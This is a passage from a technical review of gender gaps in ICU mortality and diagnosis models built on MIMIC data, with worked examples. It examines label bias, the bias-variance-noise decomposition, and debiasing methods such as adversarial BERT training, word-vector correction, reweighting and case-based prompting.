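Because the diagnosis tasks treat billing codes as the correct answers, missed diagnoses can hide a gap in recall. Suppose 100 women and 100 men have heart disease, and doctors diagnose 80 of the women and 90 of the men. The model flags 80% of the diagnosed patients and 10% of the undiagnosed ones. Its measured recall is 80% for both sexes, but it flags only 66 of the 100 women with heart disease, compared with 73 of the 100 men.

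| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 100 | 100 |
| Diagnosed and coded | 80 | 90 |
| Coded patients flagged | 64 | 72 |
| Uncoded patients flagged | 2 | 1 |
| Recall measured against the codes | 80% | 80% |
| Recall among all who have the disease | 66% | 73% |

Recall measured against the diagnosis codes is too high for both sexes, and the true 7-point gap between them disappears. Training on the same codes makes this worse, because the model learns that an undiagnosed woman's symptoms mean "no heart disease".

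Missing codes also make some correct flags count as false alarms, as with the two uncoded women whom the model flagged. This could help explain why women had more false alarms in Zhang and colleagues' tasks, but the effect is small. Suppose the model flags half of the undiagnosed patients instead of a tenth, and each group also includes 900 healthy people, 10% of whom it flags. The measured false-alarm rate would be 10.9% for women and 10.4% for men.

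### Death and decisions to limit treatment

Death is a much more reliable label than a billing code, but it depends partly on treatment decisions. Patients, families and doctors may agree not to use a ventilator or restart the heart. In Modra's data for 2011 to 2020, 7.0% of women and 5.8% of men had such a limit on treatment when they entered intensive care. In an analysis of 2018 to 2022, the figures were 9.2% and 8.1%. In Zhang and colleagues' data from Boston, discharge notes with "do not resuscitate" terms were about 1.2 times as common for women as for men.

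Hägglöf and colleagues suggest that widowhood may contribute, because marital status is linked to decisions to limit treatment, but they had no data on treatment limits. In Sweden in 2014, 41.5% of 80-year-old women were widowed, compared with 14.0% of men of that age. Doctors can also limit treatment more often for men. In *Sex-related differences in lung injury distribution and outcomes* (2026), a study of COVID-19 patients, they did so for 25% of men and 18% of women.

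In Modra's data, patients with a treatment limit had about four times the odds of dying in hospital, even after adjustment for their predicted risk. For a patient with a predicted risk of 7%, this corresponds to a risk of about 24% with a limit. At that rate, the extra 1.2 women per 100 who had a limit would add about 0.2 deaths per 100 women, less than a third of the difference between women's and men's death rates in Zhang and colleagues' cohort. The true effect is probably smaller, because doctors set limits mainly for frail patients, who are more likely to die anyway.

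Treatment limits are also unlikely to make a model miss more deaths among women. Clinicians write "dnr" (do not resuscitate) in the notes, which makes a later death easier to predict. If women have these limits more often than men, the model should predict a larger share of women's deaths than of men's.

### How staff record a patient's condition

Van Schaik and colleagues use the term "documentation bias" for measurement error in the clinical information a model learns from. They studied the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates consciousness from 3 (completely unresponsive) to 15. Staff cannot score a heavily sedated patient properly and should record that. Some enter a 3 instead, which makes the patient look comatose.

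The researchers ranked intensive-care units by how often staff entered a 3, then compared the top 5% with the bottom 5%. They tested an older model and a newer one designed to cope with such errors, both with a cut-off of 5%.

| Units | Recall, older model | False alarms, older model | Recall, newer model | False alarms, newer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most scores of 3 | 91.5% | 35.6% | 89.0% | 17.8% |
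| Fewest scores of 3 | 68.7% | 15.4% | 72.3% | 9.8% |

The older model's recall differed by 23 points between units, far more than the newer model's differed between women and men. Some of the gap between units may reflect real differences in their patients, since units with sicker patients would record more scores of 3.

Van Schaik and colleagues did not test whether staff document women and men differently. Sedation could produce a sex difference, because ventilated patients usually need it. In Modra's review of treatment, which covers 545,538 patients, women's odds of being on a ventilator were 0.83 times men's. In units that record sedated patients as unresponsive, men would therefore more often look sicker than they are. The model would then raise more false alarms for men, but Zhang and colleagues found the opposite.

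The gaps could also come from differences in the amount of text. Modra's review also found that women's stays in intensive care were about a quarter of a day shorter than men's, and shorter, less intensive stays presumably produce fewer notes. Under Zhang and colleagues' formula for combining pieces of text, shorter files would give women higher risk scores, and therefore more false alarms and higher recall. More false alarms would fit the specificity results, but higher recall would not fit the recall results. Counting the pieces of text per patient would show whether women's and men's files differ in length.

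Shorter stays could also affect who enters the data. Irene Chen, Szolovits and Ghassemi included only patients who stayed more than 48 hours, which could exclude more women than men. Zhang and colleagues' mortality cohort shows little sign of this, as it is 55.3% male, compared with 55.9% of all adults in MIMIC-III.

### Splitting a gap into bias, variance and noise

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) proposed a way to separate some of these causes. In an imagined experiment, researchers train the same kind of model many times, each time on a different random sample of patients. For each patient, they compare the majority vote of these models with the best possible prediction from the recorded information, which is "death" if more than half of the patients with that information die and "survival" otherwise.

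| Part of the error | Definition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | The majority vote differs from the best possible prediction | A more flexible model, or a different kind |
| Variance | Individual models disagree with the majority vote | More training patients, especially from the group with more errors |
| Noise | Even the best possible prediction is sometimes wrong | New information about the patients |

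"Bias" here is a statistical term and does not mean prejudice. The gap between two groups is the sum of the differences in the three parts:

gap = | (noise, women − men) + (bias, women − men) + (variance, women − men) |

For yes-or-no predictions, noise and variance carry weights. Suppose 30% of patients with a certain record die, so the best prediction is survival, which is wrong 30% of the time. If 80% of the models predict survival, the majority vote is also survival and the bias is 0. The variance is 0.2, because a fifth of the models disagree with the vote. The weight on noise is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and the expected error is:

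0.6 × 0.30 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.38

A direct count gives the same result. The 80% of models that predict survival are wrong 30% of the time, and the 20% that predict death are wrong 70% of the time, so the average error rate is 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38. If the majority vote had been wrong, the variance would be subtracted, because disagreeing with a wrong vote improves the prediction.

The method's definition of the best prediction treats a missed death and a false alarm as equally bad, so the best prediction flags only patients whose risk of death is above 50%. A hospital that sets a lower cut-off to catch more deaths would flag a patient with a 30% risk, and the method would count that deliberate choice as bias.

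Chen and colleagues also proved that if the noise differs between two groups, no model can be expected to have a gap of zero unless it gets more information or becomes worse than the best possible predictor for at least one group. They argue that most methods for making a model fairer make it worse in this way, and that researchers should accept this only when the model is already close to the best possible and there is nothing more to measure.

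### The learning-curve test

Researchers cannot observe the best possible prediction, so they cannot measure bias and noise directly. They can measure how errors change as the training data grow. Chen and colleagues train a model on samples of increasing size, record each group's error on patients it has not seen, and fit a curve:

error = α × n^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of training patients, and α, β and δ are constants estimated for each group. As n grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, leaving δ, the error that more data of the same kind cannot remove. If the curves for two groups converge, the gap came mainly from variance, and more patients would reduce it. If they level off at different heights, the gap comes from bias or noise. Researchers can then look for types of patients with especially large gaps, which may suggest what information is missing.

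The estimate of δ is unreliable. In simulated data, where Chen and colleagues knew the true answer, curves fitted to different sample sizes gave different limits.

They applied the method to notes from the first 48 hours of 25,879 MIMIC-III stays, using a logistic regression on the 10,000 most frequent words. They compared five racial and ethnic groups, not women and men. Patients recorded as "Other" had the highest error and Hispanic patients the lowest. White patients made up 71% of the total but did not have the lowest error, which is further evidence that a larger group does not automatically get better predictions.

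Errors fell in all five groups as the training data grew, and some of the differences narrowed. Other differences were concentrated in particular illnesses, such as cancer, where the error on notes ranged from 12.3% for Hispanic patients to 30.2% for the "Other" group. More training data seemed unlikely to help these patients, so Chen and colleagues recommended adding laboratory results and more detailed histories.

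Part of the racial difference in error may reflect death rates. The "Other" group had the highest death rate (18.4%) and the highest error, while Hispanic patients had the lowest death rate (10.3%) and the lowest error. When Chen and colleagues looked at missed deaths and false alarms separately, most of the groups' confidence intervals overlapped.

They did test gender on two other kinds of data. A model that predicted whether people in the US census earned more than $50,000 missed 44.8% of the high-earning women and 38.8% of the high-earning men. This gap shrank by 40% when the training data grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, but the fitted curves implied that about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data. A second model, which predicted book ratings from reviews, made larger errors for books by women, who wrote only 18% of the books reviewed. The fitted curves for female and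 male authors leveled off at almost the same error, which suggests that the gap came from a shortage of data.

Researchers could run the same test for gender on MIMIC-III, because the notes and the gender field are available. Amir and colleagues' 100 random seeds capture only part of the variance, because every run used the same training patients. Repeated splits would vary the training patients and make better use of the data than one fixed test set. If each of the 2,100 deaths in Zhang and colleagues' cohort were used once as a test case, the margin of error for the recall gap would be about 4 points, compared with 10 points for the benchmark test set.

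Even a well-run test would miss wrong labels, which Chen and colleagues leave outside the scope of their method. If billing codes omit heart disease more often in women, a model that learns this omission looks accurate, and more training data would only help it learn the omission better. The test is therefore more informative for death than for diagnoses.

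## Attempts to reduce the gaps

Researchers have tried to narrow the gaps by changing the language model, the cut-offs, the text, the training weights, the prompt and the mix of patients. Anadria and colleagues argue that researchers should understand what causes a gap before they try to repair it. Most researchers who have tried a repair on intensive-care data did not establish a cause first.

### Training BERT to hide gender

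Zhang and colleagues tried to remove information about gender from their clinical BERT during pretraining, so that others could build classifiers on the model without having to do so themselves. They used adversarial training, in which one network is trained to detect gender and another is trained to hide it.

During pretraining, BERT takes in two passages at a time and produces a list of numbers that summarises them. Zhang and colleagues added two small networks that use this summary to guess the gender of the patient in each passage. Training then minimises the sum of four errors:

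total error = gender error (first passage) + gender error (second passage) + hidden-word error + next-sentence error

Without further changes, BERT would learn to make gender easier to predict, so the researchers placed a gradient reversal step between BERT and the gender networks. A gradient measures how much an error would rise if a parameter rose slightly, and training uses it to adjust the parameter so that the error falls. The reversal step passes the summary forward unchanged but multiplies the gender gradient by −λ before it reaches BERT. The gender networks still learn to detect gender, while BERT learns to make it harder to detect.

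Suppose raising one of BERT's parameters would improve both its guesses at hidden words (a gradient of −2) and the guesses at gender (−3). Ordinary training would add these to get −5 and raise the parameter. With λ = 1, the value Zhang and colleagues used, the sum is −2 + 3 = 1, so training lowers the parameter, although this makes the hidden words harder to predict. With λ = 0.5, the sum is −0.5, and training still raises it slightly. λ therefore sets how much of its ability to predict words BERT gives up to hide gender.

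| | Original model | Adversarial model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a significant recall gap | 13 (8 favouring men) | 9 (5 favouring men) |
| Tasks with a significant parity gap | 25 | 25 |
| Tasks with a significant specificity gap | 20 (16 favouring men) | 20 (14 favouring men) |
| AUROC for death in hospital | 0.867 | 0.860 |
| AUROC for guessing the patient's gender | 0.917 | 0.867 |

The gaps hardly shrank, though predictions were almost as good as before. The number of tasks with a gap fell by four, which is not much more than the difference there might be between two training runs of the same method. The results were similar when the researchers trained BERT to hide language, ethnicity and insurance, and compared recall for nine groups. The number of tasks with a significant recall gap fell for four groups, rose for four and stayed the same for one. For Medicaid patients it fell from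 20 to 16, and for Black patients it rose from 5 to 7.

The last row of the table shows that a new classifier could still predict gender from the numbers BERT produced. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gender networks were too small to challenge BERT, and that training one of similar size would be impractical. Another possible reason is that the gender networks received only BERT's last layer, whereas the classifiers for death and diagnoses use the last four.

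If the adversary had removed all information about gender from BERT's output, a classifier built on that output would have flagged women and men equally often, even for conditions that are much more common in one gender. Zhang and colleagues suggest applying the adversary while training the classifier instead, when it could be used to equalize recall.

### Different cut-offs for women and men

Equalized-odds post-processing, which Hardt, Price and Srebro devised in 2016, changes a model's decisions without changing the model itself. Each cut-off gives a group a certain recall and false-positive rate, and choosing at random between two cut-offs gives rates in between. The method finds the pairs of rates that both groups can reach and picks the one with the lowest expected loss.

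The invented model used earlier to define the gaps flags 60% of the men who die and 50% of the women who die, and it wrongly flags 10% of the survivors of each gender. If the hospital has only these yes-or-no flags, it can equalise them by cancelling 18% of the men's flags at random and flagging 2% of the other men at random:

men's recall = 0.82 × 60% + 0.02 × 40% = 50%

men's false-positive rate = 0.82 × 10% + 0.02 × 90% = 10%

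Both gaps are now zero. The model misses 12 more of the 120 men who die, and no woman is better off.

The method has more options with risk scores than with flags, because the hospital can also lower the cut-off for women. But if the model separates dying patients from survivors less well among women at every cut-off, the method can still only equalize results by making men's worse.

John Chen and colleagues tested the method on MIMIC-III, using models trained on notes, on 17 charted measurements, and on both. It generally narrowed the gaps in recall and specificity but lowered the AUROC. Both effects were smaller when the method started from risk scores instead of flags. It sometimes widened a gap, as it did for the measurements-only model's recall in predicting death when patients were grouped by insurance. The published charts cover race and insurance, so they do not show how much the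 method would narrow a gender gap.

Part of the fall in AUROC may come from how researchers calculate it. The AUROC of a yes-or-no flag is the average of its recall and specificity, and is usually lower than the AUROC of the score behind the flag, even before any adjustment for fairness. In practice, the adjustment also requires the hospital to apply different rules to women and men, and two patients with identical records can get different flags.

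### Taking gender out of word vectors

John Chen and colleagues also tried a correction that applies only to text. Their text model is a small network built on word vectors, the lists of numbers that Cobert and colleagues used to compare words. The vector for "nurse" may be closer to the vector for "she" than to the one for "he".

The researchers used seven pairs of words, such as "he" and "she" or "son" and "daughter", to find the directions in which gendered words differ. They then removed each neutral word's component along those directions:

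w_B = Σ ⟨w, bᵢ⟩ bᵢ

w′ = (w − w_B) / ‖w − w_B‖

Here w is the word's vector, the bᵢ are the gender directions, ⟨w, bᵢ⟩ is how far the word lies along each one, and w_B is the word's gender component. The second line subtracts that component and rescales the result to length 1. For example, if w is (0.6, 0.8) and the only gender direction is (1, 0), the gender component is (0.6, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 0.8), which rescales to (0, 1).

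A final step adjusts gendered pairs, such as "he" and "she", so that every neutral word is equally close to both words in the pair. The paired words remain different from each other, so a model can still detect the patient's gender from the note.

The table shows AUROC before and after the change. John Chen and colleagues prepared separate sets of word vectors for gender and for race, but they do not say which set produced these figures.

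| Model | Death in hospital | Average over 25 diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Notes only | 0.841 → 0.790 | 0.771 → 0.831 |
| Notes and measurements | 0.886 → 0.870 | 0.829 → 0.854 |

Predictions of death got worse and predictions of diagnoses got better. It is odd that removing information helped so much with diagnoses. The rescaling may be responsible, since it changes every word's vector, including those of words unrelated to gender. Testing vectors that had only been rescaled would show whether it is.

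The effect on fairness was also mixed, as John Chen and colleagues stress. In predicting disorders of lipid metabolism, vectors with race removed narrowed the gaps between racial groups and improved the AUROC of the combined model. In predicting death, they narrowed the specificity gap between insurance groups but slightly widened the recall gap.

### Deleting gendered words

Minot and colleagues changed the notes themselves, by deleting the words that best reveal the patient's gender. They ranked every word by how often it occurs in women's notes and, separately, in men's notes. Leaving out a constant that is the same for all words, a word's score is:

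| 1/r_women^(1/3) − 1/r_men^(1/3) |^(3/4)

Here r is the word's rank, with r = 1 for the most frequent word. A word that ranks 10th in women's notes and 1,000th in men's scores 0.47. A word that ranks 1,000th and 100,000th scores 0.15, although its ranks also differ by a factor of 100. Common words were therefore deleted first. The researchers added up all the scores and deleted the highest-scoring words first until they had removed a chosen share of the total.

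To find out what the deletions removed besides gender, Minot and colleagues trained Clinical BERT to detect the ten most common diagnoses in MIMIC-III. For six of them, performance did not fall noticeably until the deletions reached about 80% of the total. At 70%, most classifiers had lost 5% to 40% of their original score, and the classifier for urinary tract infections, which was already weak, had lost all of it. The researchers also ran a simpler word-count model on 123 conditions and deleted 50% of the total. Performance changed little for most conditions, and the losses were unrelated to the share of patients who were women.

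Anadria and colleagues object that the procedure deletes medically useful words, such as "prostate", "hysterectomy" and "osteoporosis", along with "he" and "she". Minot and colleagues' own ranking of gendered words in MIMIC-III places Flomax, a drug for prostate and urinary problems, 11th and hypothyroidism 12th. These words don't describe any of the ten test diagnoses, so good results on those ten are weak reassurance that the deletions are harmless. The method does have an advantage over adversarial training, because doctors can read the list of deleted words and put some back, whereas nobody can easily tell from BERT's parameters what the model has lost.

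These tests concern diagnoses, not death, and they mainly measure how well gender can be hidden. As with the triage model retrained on neutral wording, hiding gender does not guarantee equal recall for women and men.

### Giving women more weight in training

In *Gender-sensitive word embeddings for healthcare*, Agmon, Gillis and colleagues argue that medical models should keep information about gender because it affects symptoms, drug reactions and disease rates. In their view, the problem is that much medical knowledge comes from trials with too few women. For example, women make up 51% of patients with liver cirrhosis in an Israeli health provider's records, but only 30% of participants in trials on the disease.

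They trained word vectors on 16,772 abstracts of clinical trials and repeated each abstract according to how many women took part:

| Women in the trial | Copies of the abstract |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 10 | 1 |
| 11 to 100 | 10 |
| More than 100 | 20 |

The weight depends on the number of women in the trial, not on their share of the participants. An abstract about a trial with 5,000 men and 101 women gets 20 copies, while one about a trial with 100 women and no men gets 10.

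The researchers tested the vectors on MIMIC-III by predicting which patients would return to intensive care or die within 30 days of leaving it. The input was diagnosis codes and other structured data, not notes. The AUROC for women rose from 0.67 to 0.69. It rose less for men, whose AUROC was higher to begin with, and the two scores ended up about equal. In a second test, the average error in predicting length of stay fell from 4.66 to 4.59 days for women, an improvement of less than two hours, and from 4.64 to 4.60 days for men.

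This is the most desirable result, because the worse-served group caught up and neither group did worse. But repeating abstracts gave the model far more training text than the baseline, which used each abstract once. With so few abstracts, repetition alone might improve the vectors, and the gains for men fit that explanation. A baseline with the same number of copies, assigned without regard to gender, would separate the effect of repetition from the effect of assigning copies by gender.

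Sivarajkumar, Huang and Wang (2023), in *Fair Patient Model*, weighted patients instead of abstracts. Their model compresses each MIMIC-III record into 500 numbers and learns by trying to reconstruct the record from them. The records combine thousands of structured features with 100 topics from the notes. The training error is:

error = (1/n) Σ wᵢ ‖xᵢ − xᵢ′‖²

Here xᵢ is a patient's record, xᵢ′ is the reconstruction, and the weight wᵢ is 1 divided by the frequency of the patient's gender. The data include 15,350 women and 20,001 men, so an error on a woman's record counts about 1.3 times as much as one on a man's. A separate classifier then uses the 500 numbers to predict death. The gap in the table is the share of deaths missed among women minus the share missed among men, in percentage points.

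| Death within | Gap, ordinary model | Gap, weighted model | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3.0 | 4.2 | 0.651 | 0.649 |
| 60 days | 24.6 | 0.9 | 0.618 | 0.658 |
| 90 days | 14.7 | 4.7 | 0.653 | 0.668 |
| 1 year | 10.3 | 3.4 | 0.677 | 0.690 |

The gap shrank in three of the four tasks but grew at 30 days. Sivarajkumar and colleagues describe the 30-day result as fairer too, although they define a gap of zero as ideal.

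The classifiers are so weak that the gaps may not mean much. At 30 days both models were right about 83.8% of patients, but predicting survival for everyone would be right about 84% of the time. The researchers also tried a standard method that weights each patient by

w = P(outcome) / P(outcome, given gender)

From the published counts, a woman who died within 30 days gets a weight of 0.96 and a man who died gets 1.03. Such small changes should barely affect the predictions. Yet the ratio of men's flagging rate to women's went from 0.17 with the ordinary model to 3.05 with this method. Swings of that size suggest that the measures vary a great deal between training runs, which casts doubt on the weighted model's gains as well. (Reweighting also cost Al Noman and colleagues' model much of its recall.)

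### Showing a language model its past mistakes

Researchers can also change a large language model's predictions by changing the prompt, without retraining the model. Gangxiong Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model–Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting*, did this with Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The input was structured data from the first day in intensive care, such as laboratory results and severity scores, rather than notes. They tested the prompts on 13,546 patients from MIMIC-IV, of whom 1,965 died.

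They began by running the model on training patients and collecting about 400 cases that it had got wrong. They also changed one demographic detail at a time and used GPT-4 to see whether the prediction moved, and labelled the cases where it did as possibly biased. For each new patient, the method works as follows:

1. Find past mistakes about patients of similar age, gender and race.
2. Among these, compare the clinical measurements, with a penalty when a measurement falls in a different risk range.
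3. If the best match scores above 0.8, add that case and its true outcome to the prompt. For about 30% of patients no case qualifies, and the model gets an ordinary prompt.

The researchers compared this with a basic prompt, a prompt that told the model not to rely on age, sex or ethnicity, and a prompt that also asked for step-by-step reasoning.

| Prompt | AUROC | Men's deaths missed | Women's deaths missed | Gap |
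|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.806 | 30.6% | 22.3% | 8.3 points |
| Fairness instruction | 0.791 | 33.6% | 26.7% | 7.0 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.785 | 24.2% | 20.7% | 3.5 points |
| Past case | 0.873 | 25.9% | 25.6% | 0.3 points |

With the basic prompt, the model missed more deaths among men than among women, the reverse of the usual concern. Adding past cases to the prompt nearly closed the gap, partly because the model then missed more deaths among women. The past cases also raised the AUROC to about the level of XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning method that scored 0.866. The fairness instruction narrowed the gap slightly but made the model miss more deaths in both sexes.

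The figures by sex that Gangxiong Zhang and colleagues report conflict with their overall results. With past cases, the overall recall of 85.0% implies that the model missed 15% of deaths, but the reported rate is above 25% for each sex. With step-by-step reasoning, the overall recall implies that it missed 36.8%, well above the figure for either sex. The overall recall figures agree with the published precision and specificity. The figures by sex may come from a different cut-off or run, so the size of the improvement in fairness is uncertain.

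The method also doesn't make the model ignore demographics. In one published example, the model lowered its risk estimate for an Asian man from 0.55 to 0.45, and its output gave as a reason a tendency to overestimate risk for non-white patients in similar cases. The change may correct a real error, but it makes race an explicit reason for the prediction.

### Adding patients from other sources

If a model does worse for a group because it was trained on too few examples from that group, more data should help. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested this with structured data and with groups defined by race, not gender. They trained models on 1,000 patients from one of 12 American hospitals in the eICU database, then added 1,000 more from either the same hospital or another one.

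At one hospital, added data improved accuracy overall and for white and Black patients, but almost always lowered it for patients recorded as "Other". Adding data from the same hospital usually helped, but was often not the best choice.

Tan and colleagues predicted in-hospital death in MIMIC-IV, treating each type of admission as a separate data source. Adding elective patients to urgent ones raised overall accuracy by 0.9 points but lowered it by 1.1 points for Hispanic patients. Adding emergency patients to urgent ones lowered accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 points. These two losses are weak evidence because the urgent group contains only 17 Black and 16 Hispanic patients, and 4.2% of 17 is less than one patient.

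Tan and colleagues tried choosing the data source with the highest share of the target group, the one with the most patients from that group, and the one most similar to the test hospital, but none of these rules reliably predicted an improvement. A better guide was the mean discrepancy, the difference between the share of a group that the model flags and the share that has the outcome. If 10% of a group die and the model flags 25%, it must be wrong about at least 15% of the group. Sources that reduced this discrepancy tended to raise accuracy, which is partly true by definition because the discrepancy sets a minimum error rate.

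Tan and colleagues also recalibrated the models after adding data and conclude that the combination gives the best results, but their averages only partly support this. With the worst choice of source, recalibration turned a loss of 3.4 points for white patients into a gain of 1.2, but it increased the loss from 4.1 points to 5.9 for Black patients and from 3.4 to 13.0 for "Other" patients.

Tan and colleagues' design would work for gender with little change, and the groups would be far larger. However, extra data can remove only the part of a gap that comes from variance.

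### Making predictions worse for the better-served group

Several of these methods narrow a gap partly by making predictions worse for the group that had better ones, which philosophers call levelling down. Zhang and colleagues write that it is unclear whether using such a model in healthcare would be ethical, and would leave the decision to healthcare providers, case by case.

The objection is strongest when a repair helps nobody. In the invented example, randomly cancelling men's flags leaves 12 more dying men without a flag, and the model still misses the same 70 women, who were the reason the gap mattered. Irene Chen, Johansson and Sontag likewise treat a deliberate loss of accuracy as a last resort.

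The argument changes when care is limited. Suppose senior doctors can visit only the 316 patients whom the invented model flags, and the cut-off is a 25% risk of death. If the scores are accurate, men just above the cut-off and women just below it have nearly the same risk. Giving 12 of these men's places to 12 of these women would mean flagging about three fewer of the men who die and three more of the women who die. The total number of deaths flagged would stay the same, while the recall gap would fall from 10 points to about 5. Further exchanges would lower the total, because the men losing places would be at higher risk than the women gaining them. Exchanging places leaves men worse off but benefits women, which random cancelling does not.

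Equal recall also helps in practice, because without it a doctor may forget that the absence of a flag is less reassuring for a woman than for a man. But a hospital could also avoid this problem by showing doctors an accurate risk for each patient instead of a flag.

Some losses of accuracy may not be real, because a debiased model that correctly flags more undiagnosed women will score worse against billing codes. This explanation hardly applies to predictions of death.

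With the case-based prompts, the model did better for men and worse for women. If women and men in the test set died at about the same rate, roughly 880 women and 1,085 men died. Taking the published figures by sex at face value, the model correctly predicted about 51 more deaths among men than it did with the basic prompt, and 29 fewer among women. Someone who counts only the total would prefer the new prompt because it misses about 22 fewer deaths, but someone who thinks a repair should not harm the group that was doing better would reject it.

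The hospital could use the basic prompt for women and the prompt with past cases for men. The model would then miss 22.3% of women's deaths and 25.9% of men's, a gap of 3.6 points instead of 8.3, and neither rate would be higher than before. Giving women the prompt with past cases as well would close the rest of the gap, but the model would miss 29 more women's deaths without catching any more of the men's. Gangxiong Zhang and colleagues do not report false alarms by sex, and the basic prompt may miss fewer women only because it flags more of them.
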